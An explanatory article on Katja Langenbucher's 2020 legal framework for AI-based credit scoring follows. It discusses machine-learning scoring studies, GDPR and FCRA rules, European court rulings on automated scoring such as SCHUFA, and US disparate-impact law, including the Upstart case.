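# Katja Langenbucher's "Responsible A.I.-based Credit Scoring – A Legal Framework" (2020)

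## The article and the scoring methods it examines

Credit scoring turns information about a loan applicant into a number, the credit score, that predicts how likely the applicant is to repay. Lenders use the score to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. In the 2010s, some lenders began using data from phones, social networks and web browsers and processing it with machine learning, in which a computer derives a prediction rule from past cases. In "Responsible A.I.-based Credit Scoring – A Legal Framework" (2020), Katja Langenbucher examined how European Union and United States law should judge this practice.

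Langenbucher is a professor of civil, commercial and banking law at Goethe University Frankfurt and a regular visitor at Fordham Law School in New York. In the abstract, she says the article compares EU and US data protection and anti-discrimination law, which suggests what might count as responsible scoring, and explains how public authorities and private claimants can enforce the rules.

The article begins on page 527 of the European Business Law Review, volume 31, issue 4 (2020). Langenbucher's own list, *Publications Katja Langenbucher*, gives the same journal, year and page. Fordham's repository lists Langenbucher (2020), *Responsible A.I. Credit Scoring*, under a different journal, the European Law Review, volume 25, page 1, but the author's list is the better source. Langenbucher's similarly titled 2022 chapter with Patrick Corcoran, about the US lender Upstart, is a separate work.

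The abstract gives the article's question and main concerns but not the steps of its argument. The closest substitute for those steps is a set of undated lecture slides, Langenbucher's *Algorithmic Credit Scoring*, which covers the same comparison of EU and US law. Her papers from 2021 onwards return to the subject, but they are evidence only of her later views.

### From the loan officer to machine learning

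Lenders want to know the probability of default, the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay as agreed. The borrower usually knows more about this than the lender, who has to judge it from what can be observed.

For a long time, loan officers read those signs. In a later working paper, *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* (2023), Langenbucher recalls the traditional formula of "capital, capacity, and character" and notes that in the 1960s credit managers still treated character as the foundation of creditworthiness. But character is vague and hard to measure, and Langenbucher remarks in the slides that such intuitive decisions often involved cognitive errors and implicit bias.

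Statistics offered something more uniform. Lenders had begun to profit from it in the 1930s, and the US company Fair Isaac & Co. later gave its name to the FICO score, which rests on a fixed number of standardised variables. FICO is a scoring firm, a company that calculates scores and supplies them to lenders; SCHUFA is the best-known German one. The firm gathers records of past borrowers, notes a few facts about each (outstanding loans, late payments, number of credit cards) and whether the person defaulted, and then looks for the weights that best separate the two groups. A common technique is logistic regression, which puts the probability of default *p* at

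*p* = e^*z* / (1 + e^*z*), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant and each *b* is its weight, so anyone can see how much each fact counts. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), a study of a German online shop, estimated a weight of 1.66 for a typing error in the customer's email address. Such an error therefore multiplies the odds of default by e^1.66, or about 5.25, raising a 1% risk to roughly 5%.

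Lenders chose the short list of variables for commercial reasons. They could have found more good borrowers by investigating every applicant thoroughly, but, as Langenbucher explains in the 2023 paper, this was slow and usually cost more than the extra loans would earn, so most lenders preferred speed and volume.

Credit scoring then changed in both its data and its method. Lenders began to use alternative data, meaning information outside the usual credit history. Examples in Langenbucher's slides range from education and GPS data to spelling mistakes in text messages and how often a person charges a phone. One popular technique is the random forest, which Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2020) explain with a toy case in *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials*. If 5% of borrowers over 25 default and 8% of younger ones do, a "tree" splits applicants at 25 and predicts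 the default rate of their age group. Real trees split many times, on many variables. A random forest grows many trees on random resamples of the past loans and averages their predictions. It can pick up combinations of variables that a logistic regression misses unless someone adds them to the model. For example, a late-night order might matter only when it comes from a new customer.

Thin-file applicants, who have too little credit history for a conventional score to be informative, have the most to gain. Many are young, and others have never borrowed from a bank. Lenders can't tell them apart, and because their average default rate is high, lenders refuse most of them or charge them all for the average risk. Additional information helps lenders distinguish between them, so those who turn out to be good risks can now get a loan. Langenbucher in 2023 calls these applicants "invisible primes",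 a term from earlier research on lending. But someone with a passable conventional score may look worse once the lender knows about their phone, their email provider and the hour of the purchase.

### What studies of the period found

Berg and colleagues put this to the test with 270,399 purchases from a furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop shipped first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each order over €100 amounted to a small loan. A customer who ignored three reminders counted as a defaulter. The researchers had a conventional score for 94% of the orders, and for all of them ten variables that a website collects when somebody visits or registers:

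- the type of device and its operating system;
- the route by which the customer reached the site, and whether the settings blocked tracking;
- the time of day;
- the email provider, and whether the address contained a name, a number or a typing error;
- whether the customer wrote everything in lower case.

Berg and colleagues compared the two sources using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect model 100%. The conventional score alone reached 68.3%, the ten variables alone 69.6%, and the two together 73.6%. The combination did better because the sources overlap so little, with a correlation of only about 10%. Although the data were new, they analysed them with ordinary logistic regression, an old method.

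For the 15,591 orders from customers without a conventional score, the ten variables reached 72.2%. Part of that was overfitting, meaning that the model had matched chance patterns in the same data the researchers used to test it. When Berg and colleagues estimated the model on one half of the orders and tested it on the other, the figure fell to 68.3%, still close to the 68.8% for customers who had a score.

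Thin-file customers got little or no more credit as a result, which makes the study less encouraging than its headline numbers suggest. The shop introduced the ten variables on 19 October 2015, and Berg and colleagues compared the weeks before and after. Among larger orders, and orders from customers unknown to the shop's first credit bureau, the share that the shop accepted on credit barely moved, from 39.0% to 40.1%, while the default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%. For customers without a score, the acceptance rate stayed at around 10%, and the default rate fell from 11.65% to 6.44%. The shop had previously chosen among these customers by neighbourhood, so the new variables changed which of them got credit. The shop told the researchers that it could not have sustained the old default rate. This is plausible, though it rests on the firm's word, and if it is true, the realistic alternative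 was no credit at all for customers without a score.

The AUC figures also describe only customers who had already passed a screening, because the shop turned away anyone with a predicted default rate above 10% and used the ten variables in that prediction throughout the main sample. The customers were buying goods such as lamps on invoice, so the results may not carry over to mortgages. Berg and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that, among customers who came back later, those with the better digital footprint had also seen their conventional scores develop better. The Review of Financial Studies published their article in July 2020 with its main conclusion unchanged.

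The Indian study is closer to the kind of lending that concerned Langenbucher. Agarwal and colleagues obtained 417,578 loan applications made from February 2016 to November 2018 to a lender that operates only through a phone app. The loans lasted 15 to 180 days and ranged from 10,000 to 200,000 rupees (about $140 to $2,800). About 13.5% of borrowers defaulted. Applicants let the lender see which apps they had installed, how many contacts they had and, for a large subsample, their call logs.

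The conventional score predicted default poorly here, with an AUC of 59%. Apps, contacts and similar phone data did only slightly better, at 60.5%. Adding call logs made a larger difference, raising the combined model's AUC to 66%. Defaulters concentrated their calls on fewer people and missed more of the calls they received. When a random forest was tested on held-out borrowers, the gap was much wider, with about 58% for the score and about 77% for the phone data. For borrowers without a score, the simpler regression reached 58%, about the same as the conventional score for borrowers who had one.

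Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how many refused applicants the lender could have accepted. They trained a model on approved borrowers, applied it to the refused applicants, and counted those with a predicted probability of default below 10%, a little under the actual default rate. This group included 42% of refused applicants with a conventional score and 36% of those without one. These figures are the weakest in the paper. Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, because they never received loans, and the lender may have had reasons for refusal that the data do not show. The researchers also balanced the numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters in the training data, which distorts predicted probabilities unless corrected afterwards. The applicants were not India's poorest, either. They had to submit a salary slip, and they earned roughly three times the country's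 median income per head.

Later work helps to separate the two changes that the early enthusiasm ran together. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the US non-profit FinRegLab, built models from credit reports, from bank-account data and from both, each time once with logistic regression and once with machine learning. They checked the predictions against accounts that US consumers opened in 2018 and 2019. Starting from credit reports and logistic regression, with an AUC of 86.5%, bank-account data added 0.3 percentage points and machine learning added 1.8. Both together added 2.0. At a strict cut-off of 3% risk the approval rate rose from 65.2% by half a point with the new data, by 2.5 points with the new method and by 3 points with both. (The far higher AUC than in the German study does not make the American score a better one, since the measure depends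 heavily on who is in the sample.)

For people who already have a credit history, the method seems to matter more than the data. Zhao and Cochran's study included few consumers without a credit history. They suspect bank-account data would have helped such people more, but say they cannot establish this. Two large lenders, JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, supported the study.

*Who Benefits from Alternative Data for Credit Scoring?* (Lee, Yang and Anderson, 2026) fills some of the gap with evidence from Peru, combining loyalty-card purchases with the national credit registry. Adding the purchases raised the approval rate for applicants without a credit history from 16% to between 31% and 48%, and changed little for everyone else. As one would expect, the purchase data helped by separating the predicted risks of people who had previously looked the same.

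Lenders may not use the information in this way. In a 2025 lecture, *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing*, Manju Puri, one of the researchers behind the German study, cited the German and Indian studies as reasons to think access could widen. Puri added that there was little evidence that US financial technology firms had widened it.

### Why a more accurate score can still be unfair or opaque

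In the article's abstract, Langenbucher accepts that some borrowers benefit from the new methods. She is concerned about the others, especially when a method has a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule disadvantages a group with a protected characteristic without sufficient justification. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, on the basis of which the law forbids unequal treatment.

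Accuracy does not rule this out. In the German data, 1.79% of orders from Android devices ended in default, against 1.07% for Apple's iOS, so a model that marks down Android users predicts better than one that ignores the device. But it also marks down the customers behind the more than 98% of Android orders that did not end in default. If members of an ethnic minority own Android phones more often than other people, the phone becomes a proxy, a seemingly neutral variable that correlates with a protected characteristic. The minority then pays more for credit, although nobody recorded anyone's ethnicity. Berg and colleagues found only weak links between their ten variables and gender, age or postcode, but they did not check for links with ethnicity.

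The AUC is a single figure for everyone in the sample, so it can also hide a model's poor ranking of a small group when the model ranks the majority well. Past lending decisions make this problem worse. If lenders used to refuse most members of a group, few repayment records are available to estimate that group's risk, and those records come from the unusual members who were approved.

Opacity is a separate defect. A lender using a logistic regression with ten variables can tell a refused applicant which facts counted and by how much, but a model that averages hundreds of decision trees has no such list of weights. Berg and colleagues warn that supervisors and auditors will find these models harder to check, particularly where lenders combine digital traces with machine learning. Few borrowers would even guess that the hour of an order or a typing error could affect their credit.

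Customers who guessed which behaviour affected their scores might change it. Berg and colleagues compare a well-kept digital footprint to the expensive suit that people once wore to the bank, although the suit was needed only for the visit, while the footprint would require lasting changes in daily habits. A customer who wanted a good score from the German shop would have to buy a more expensive phone, pay for email, ignore advertisements and stop shopping at night. If enough customers could do this cheaply, the variables would stop being predictive. If it remained expensive, the score would reward those who could afford it.

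Langenbucher's remaining worry in the abstract is that, before any score exists, a firm may collect a borrower's data without consent or use them in a way the borrower does not understand.

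## Checking whether the data may be used and who answers for the score

Two firms often share the work behind a loan decision. The lender deals with the applicant, while a scoring firm may hold most of the data and never meet the applicant at all. In her slides, Langenbucher sorts US and EU data protection law by these two roles:

| | Lender | Scoring firm |
|---|---|---|
| **US** | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act: access to personal data and safeguards for them; notice when the lender shares data with unaffiliated firms; sometimes a right to opt out. The FCRA applies only to credit report data. | FCRA: a permissible purpose for supplying a report to a third party, but not for collecting data; borrower rights to disclosure of the score, correction of wrong data, and compensation if the firm was at fault. |
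| **EU** | GDPR: a legitimate reason for any collection or processing, such as freely given consent; explicit consent for protected categories of data; strict rules on profiling and fully automated decisions; rights of access, correction, erasure, portability and restriction; strict liability for damage. | GDPR: the same duties as the lender. |

The US rules depend on the kind of firm and the kind of record. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 covers the personal data of financial firms' customers, and the FCRA covers consumer reports, which leaves gaps between the two laws. The GDPR applies to both firms because both process personal data.

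Langenbucher calls both firms "data processors" in the slides, but the term has a narrower meaning in the GDPR. A controller determines the purposes and means of processing, while a processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a cloud company does when it stores a bank's loan files. The controller must be able to prove that it follows the data protection principles and must answer applicants' requests for access. If scoring firms were only processors, applicants would have to take most complaints to the lender. But a firm that chooses its own data, weighs them by its own method and sells the result to many lenders is a controller in its own right. The German court that referred *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, to the EU Court of Justice described both firms as controllers. Langenbucher's list of duties is therefore sound, although "data processors" is the wrong term for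 the firms.

### One location record in two legal systems

Suppose a lender's app uses GPS to record where an applicant's phone is each night, and a scoring firm finds that people who move around a lot default more often.

According to Langenbucher, a lender in the US needs no particular legal ground to collect the record. The lender must notify the customer before sharing the record with an unaffiliated firm, and the customer can sometimes opt out. The FCRA doesn't apply as long as the lender uses the record only in its own model. Once a consumer reporting agency puts the record into a report, the agency needs a permissible purpose to pass the report on, and the borrower gains rights. Langenbucher's December 2023 commentary, *The European Court of Justice Tightens the Requirements for Credit Scoring*, mentions a free report each year and a right to dispute incomplete or inaccurate information.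 A borrower who loses money through an error can claim compensation, but only if the agency was at fault. Some companies that gather data for financial technology firms try to avoid the FCRA by claiming to be mere conduits. If that argument succeeds, the location record from a borrower's phone can be used in a score without the borrower having any of these rights.

In the EU, the lender needs a legal ground before it collects anything. The slides mention only consent, but the GDPR lists six grounds, and the CJEU named three as likely to matter in scoring:

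- consent;
- necessity for a contract with the applicant;
- the firm's legitimate interests, unless the applicant's interests outweigh them.

Even with a legal ground, the lender may collect data only for a specified purpose and only as far as that purpose requires. An app that collected a user's location to show the nearest branch can't simply reuse it for scoring. Location data showing nightly visits to a hospital or weekly visits to a mosque may also reveal the user's health or religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

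Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act adds that a firm may use a score only if the data are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. It also forbids scores based on address data alone and requires the firm to tell people before using their address. These address rules fit this example well because a location record is in effect a very detailed address. However, the Wiesbaden court that referred the SCHUFA case seriously doubted that the paragraph was compatible with the GDPR.

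The lender must inform the applicant when it collects the record. The scoring firm must separately inform the applicant because it obtained the record from someone else. The applicant can ask either firm for access to the record and have errors corrected. Compensation is easier to obtain than in the US, but calling liability "strict" goes a little far, since under Article 82 of the GDPR a firm is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage.

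Gikay (2021), in *The American Way*, disputes that such differences leave US consumers worse off. Gikay argues that the US and European systems respond to automated credit scoring fairly similarly, and that neither can cope with models that nobody can explain. This is hard to accept for data collection, because a European applicant has rights before the lender records anything. The two systems are more alike in what applicants can find out after a refusal.

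### Consent from someone who needs the loan

Langenbucher illustrates consent with the Planet49 case. The company ran an online promotional lottery and showed participants a pre-ticked box that gave an analytics service permission to track their behaviour on advertising partners' sites. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that this was not valid consent, because users had to untick the box to refuse. A lender's app would therefore have to leave location sharing off until the applicant turns it on.

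That settles how an applicant must consent, but not whether the applicant does so freely. Anyone can decline to enter a lottery, but someone who needs money for a car repair and can't continue the application without sharing their location has little choice, even though they turn the switch on themselves. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, an important factor is whether the firm made the contract conditional on data it does not need for that contract. If other lenders assess risk without tracking phones, the location record looks useful rather than necessary, even though a lender could argue that every loan requires a risk assessment.

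Consent is most convincing when the lender also offers an ordinary assessment. Applicants with little credit history don't really have that alternative, so the people who could gain most from alternative data are also the least free to refuse its use. Making location sharing optional may not help them either, because refusal can count against them in the model. In the study of the German furniture shop, the setting that blocked tracking was one of the ten variables.

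Langenbucher lists "Consent & Scoring" as an open issue at the end of the slides. Arnal (2025), in *Unfit for purpose*, considers both consent and contractual necessity difficult for scoring firms to rely on, and would prefer a legal basis written specifically for the credit sector.

### When the scoring firm itself decides

Scoring firms used to tell people who complained about a refusal that the lender had made the decision. SCHUFA said this to a woman known in the judgment as OQ, after a lender had refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. Whether this was enough mattered a good deal, because SCHUFA holds data on 68 million people and has a de facto monopoly in Germany, as Langenbucher wrote in 2023.

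The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's process was automated. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score when a lender draws strongly on it, so the scoring firm must answer for the calculation. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal by the bank.

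The judges also reasoned that if only the lender counted as the decision-maker, an applicant could not demand an explanation from the scoring firm. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how the firm arrived at it.

The Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Legitimate interests may justify collecting the data, but not making the decision. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can comment on the decision, contest it and demand that a human review it. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) lists the same rights in a report on SCHUFA.

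All this depends on how lenders use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding, so a lender that gives real weight to other information may produce a different result. According to Langenbucher, SCHUFA encouraged its clients to consider enough additional factors that the score would no longer be paramount. Applicants can hardly tell whether a bank has done so or has only changed its paperwork. The German regional court LG Bayreuth eased this problem in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) by presuming that a business that pays for scores relies strongly on them, unless someone proves otherwise.

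### What a refused applicant can learn

In the US, the ECOA requires a creditor that turns someone down to send a notice with the specific reasons, meaning the key factors behind the refusal. Langenbucher explains that the notice exists to help applicants who want to sue for discrimination. The FCRA separately entitles consumers to see their file at the reporting agency, though not scores or other risk predictors. The statute provides for disclosure of the score in a separate request, so the right to that disclosure listed in her slides does not contradict this exclusion.

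The European counterpart is a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In 2023 Langenbucher wondered whether courts would accept something like the American notice or require details of the method. She expected that firms with black-box models could rarely provide those details.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lies somewhere in between. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a scoring firm, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm sent her information that showed very good credit standing and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different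 data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the firm's answer.

The Court of Justice required less technical detail than that. A firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person understands which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step is not sufficient, because most people could not follow it, and a firm may not withhold an explanation because its model is complex. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. With the German shop's model, for instance, a customer could learn how much lower the estimated risk would have been without the typing error in the email address. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the result it had shown the woman differed from the one that led to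 her refusal.

A firm can no longer refuse an applicant access outright because the information contains trade secrets. If the firm considers the information secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

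Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, doubt that the ruling helps consumers. Many "what if" explanations can be true of the same refusal. An applicant might have passed with one credit card fewer or with an address in another district, and the firm would probably rather mention the credit card. Without access to the model, nobody outside the firm can see what it left out, so Langenbucher and Bauer want a neutral body to produce the explanations. They also object that withholding the formula prevents experts from auditing it on consumers' behalf. But they think explaining a single score poses little danger to trade secrets, because it is typically impossible to reconstruct the whole model from one.

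The American notice reveals less about the score than the European right does, but consumers receive it without asking, whether or not a machine made the decision. The European right applies only if there was an automated decision. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), enforced that condition strictly. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and a lower court held that the scoring firm owed him an explanation because its clients generally relied on such scores. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the judgment because the lower court had not identified any actual decision that affected him. Someone who only suspects that a poor score led to worse terms may therefore learn nothing about its logic. On this point, Gikay's view that the two systems offer similar protection is more persuasive.

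### Authorities, private claims and the pending reform

The clearest example of enforcement since the SCHUFA ruling concerns an energy contract. In October 2023 an agent applied to the Austrian supplier Unsere Wasserkraft on a customer's behalf. The supplier sent a welcome email and, about a minute later, a refusal. It had automatically looked up the customer's score with the scoring firm KSV1870. The score was 403, and the supplier apparently rejected anyone with 400 or more. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, 403 meant a 3.53% probability of default within a year. After the customer complained, KSV1870 recalculated the score as 337, or 1.98%. By the time the supplier offered him different terms, he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

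The privacy group noyb took his case to the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), which decided on 25 September 2025 that both companies had made an automated decision. The authority allowed the supplier's decision because it considered automation necessary for concluding contracts. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and checking them manually at half an hour each would have taken 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 had broken the prohibition because it had no contract with the customer, no consent from him and no law authorising the decision.

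The division is legally tidy but odd in practice, because the supplier may automate a decision that depends on a score KSV1870 may not lawfully produce. The authority also interprets necessity broadly. If staff costs are enough to establish it, any large lender could make the same argument.

Neither company had given a sufficient explanation. KSV1870 had told the customer that a variable could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority dismissed this as trivial because no other effect is conceivable. It gave the firm four weeks to disclose which data and statistical principles it had used, how each item influenced the score and what the consequences could be, all in terms an average person would understand. It also banned KSV1870 from calculating scores about this customer for automated decisions without his consent, though the ban covers only him.

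KSV1870's standard terms require its clients to guarantee compliance with data protection law and to indemnify the firm, according to heise's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*. Such a clause can settle which company bears the cost, but it doesn't release KSV1870 from its duties to the applicant. noyb (2025) expected the companies to appeal, which would normally suspend the order. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on an appeal.

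Authorities can also impose fines. In the same month, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for answering rejected credit card applicants with boilerplate, the privacy blog datenschutz-notizen reports. A fine may deter other firms, but the applicants receive none of it. To get compensation, they must bring a private claim and show that they suffered damage. The Bayreuth presumption came from such a claim, and it helps claimants because the companies hold the evidence of how a lender uses scores.

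Private actions can also continue where official ones stall. noyb won before the authority and the Federal Administrative Court against CRIF, another scoring firm, and the address publisher that had supplied it with data. By noyb's account, both companies refused to comply, and noyb has also pursued an injunction on behalf of consumers generally. Both routes are slow. OQ complained to the Hessian authority in October 2018, five years before the SCHUFA ruling. The woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case won a decision in 2019, and the courts were still arguing over how to enforce it in 2025.

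In the US, private claimants can seek damages under the FCRA or use a refusal notice as evidence of discrimination. On the public enforcement side, the Dodd-Frank Act also authorized the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to write rules under the FCRA.

The EU may soon change Article 22. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text from April 2026, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but would let firms rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have taken the same decision. The member states agreed their position in October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, but they still had to negotiate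 with the European Parliament, where Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found strong disagreement between the camps. The April wording would reduce the legal risk for lenders that automate refusals, but it would do little for a scoring firm like KSV1870, which has no contract with the applicant.

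## Checking whether a score discriminates

A lender can obtain its data lawfully and explain its scores, yet still refuse applicants from one ethnic group far more often than those from another. The ECOA prohibits creditors from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have exercised their rights under consumer credit law.

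The EU had no equivalent rule for loans when Langenbucher's article appeared. Its directives on race and sex cover goods and services available to the public. Langenbucher explains in her 2023 paper that a loan usually falls outside that description because the lender's decision depends on who the borrower is. Most lending cases therefore fell under national law until the EU added a ban on discrimination to its Consumer Credit Directive.

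### Unequal treatment and unequal results

A lender that charges women more because they are women commits disparate treatment, or direct discrimination in EU terms. Neither system accepts group statistics as a justification. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The EU Court of Justice rejected the same reasoning from insurers in 2011. A lender therefore can't use sex or race as a variable, however well it predicts default. Age is a partial exception in the US, where a statistically sound scoring system may include it as long as it does not count against elderly applicants.

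A refusal can be discriminatory even if the protected characteristic was not the only reason for it. A US claimant generally has to show that the decision would have been different without that characteristic. In the EU, a claimant need only establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the lender must then disprove it. This helps make up for European claimants' lack of an American-style right to obtain the other side's documents.

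Few lenders put race into a model, so most disputes about scores concern disparate impact (indirect discrimination in the EU). In both systems, the claimant has to identify a neutral variable or practice and show that it disadvantages a protected group; unequal figures alone are not enough. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the leading US case, an employer required manual workers to pass an intelligence test that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and did not measure whether they could do the job. The standard European example is worse conditions for part-time workers, most of whom are women.

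The lender can then defend the practice. In her slides, Langenbucher describes the US defence as "manifest business necessity", with no less discriminatory alternative available. The EU defence is a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate and necessary means. Predicting default is a legitimate aim under both. The 2020 article evidently discussed these defences, since she cites it in the 2023 paper for comparing the two doctrines in consumer credit.

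### Disparate impact in US lending since July 2026

It has never been certain whether the ECOA covers disparate impact. In 1977, the Federal Reserve wrote an "effects test" into Regulation B, which implements the Act. It relied on congressional reports, including a Senate report that named *Griggs* as a guide and left courts and agencies "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court never ruled on this, so the slides say only that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and some courts "suggest" applying the doctrine.

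The CFPB has since reversed its position. In April 2025 President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed a new rule that November and adopted it unchanged in April 2026, although most of the about 64,500 comments it received were opposed. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the effects test and states that the Act does not provide for one. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

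The CFPB's main argument is about wording. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and in 2015 the Supreme Court read that phrase as referring to consequences as well as motives. The ECOA lacks that phrase and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, which the CFPB does not read as referring to effects. Opponents replied that *Griggs* had used the same words to describe disparate impact shortly before Congress wrote the ECOA. The CFPB also feared that lenders worried about liability would begin to consider race when they designed their policies.

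For an ordinary personal loan, federal regulation no longer recognises disparate impact. A lender still breaks the law if it chooses a neutral variable as a proxy in order to disadvantage a protected group. Home loans remain subject to the Fair Housing Act and the 2015 ruling, and some states have their own laws against disparate impact. Private claimants can still argue that the ECOA itself covers disparate impact because, as the CFPB acknowledges, courts ultimately decide what a statute means.

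Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the question to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. That forecast is reasonable given the wording, although the Senate report is unusually direct evidence of what Congress wanted.

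The EU's anti-discrimination directives define indirect discrimination expressly, so European regulators could not remove it by reinterpreting them.

### Upstart and the college variable

In the slides, Langenbucher breaks a disparate-impact case into four questions: which variable is the proxy, which groups to compare, how large a difference counts, and which defences succeed. Her example is Upstart, an online lender that looks for good borrowers among applicants with little credit history and asks them which colleges they attended and what degrees they earned.

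The suspected proxy for race is the applicant's college, because some US colleges have mostly Black or Hispanic students. The slides call this "educational redlining", after the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods.

The Student Borrower Protection Center, a US non-profit, tested the idea in *Educational Redlining* (2020). It compared the loans Upstart offered hypothetical applicants who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, faced a higher origination fee and interest rate than a graduate of New York University. The result was similar for New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students.

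This shows that the college affected the price, but not that removing the college would have helped Black applicants as a group. Langenbucher raised this objection in 2023. Upstart also used employment history and other variables that may carry much of the same information, so the model might have reached the same result without the college. The testers couldn't check this because they had no access to the model and so couldn't run it without that variable. A comparison of three colleges also can't show how Black applicants fared overall.

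Upstart already had a no-action letter, which it obtained from the CFPB in 2017. The CFPB explained that this meant its staff had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the ECOA. The agency did not endorse the model or any variable. In return for the letter, Upstart had to compare its model with a hypothetical one that used traditional credit data and no machine learning.

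Ficklin and Watkins (2019) published the results in the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and average interest rates (including fees) on approved loans were 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Applicants with FICO scores from 620 to 660 were about twice as likely to get a loan, and those under 25 were 32% more likely. The tests showed no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that required further analysis under the compliance plan. Upstart ran these simulations itself, and the CFPB did not replicate them.

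Even if the figures are right, they compare one model with another, whereas anti-discrimination law compares one group with another. Suppose a traditional model approved 50 of every 100 white applicants and 35 of every 100 Black applicants. If both numbers rose by 27%, the new model would approve about 64 and 44. Both groups would be better off, but Black applicants would still have 0.70 times the white approval rate, and the gap would have grown from 15 to 19 percentage points. Langenbucher made the same point about the CFPB's comparison in 2023, adding that Black applicants still did worse than white applicants under Upstart's model in approvals, fees and interest rates.

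When the CFPB renewed the letter in 2020, it required closer checks. Upstart had to test variables and groups of variables for disparate impact, measure accuracy separately for each demographic group, and look for less discriminatory models. The CFPB terminated the letter in June 2022 at Upstart's request, because the company wanted to add new variables without waiting for the regulator to review them.

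### Whom to compare, and how large a gap counts

Whether a score appears to discriminate can depend greatly on which applicants are compared. In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Group A includes 600 people with high incomes, and group B includes 240.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 480 of 600 (80%) | 192 of 240 (80%) | 1.00 |
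| Low income | 120 of 400 (30%) | 228 of 760 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.70 |

The lender has to justify a large gap if a court compares all applicants, but the gap disappears if the court compares only people with similar incomes.

Lenders will argue for the narrower comparison, and they have a good case for holding income constant, because income bears directly on whether someone can repay. The Supreme Court has also said that defendants should not be held liable for racial disparities they did not create. But a court that compared only applicants who are identical on every variable in a model would never find disparate impact, because such applicants always get the same score. The court also should not hold the disputed variable constant. Comparing Howard graduates only with other Howard graduates would hide any effect of the college on their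 scores.

A separate problem is deciding how large a gap between groups counts as evidence of discrimination. Lenders and their advisers often borrow the four-fifths threshold from guidelines that US agencies issued for employers in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In lending, the threshold is only a rule of thumb. EU directives refer to a "particular disadvantage" and give no percentage.

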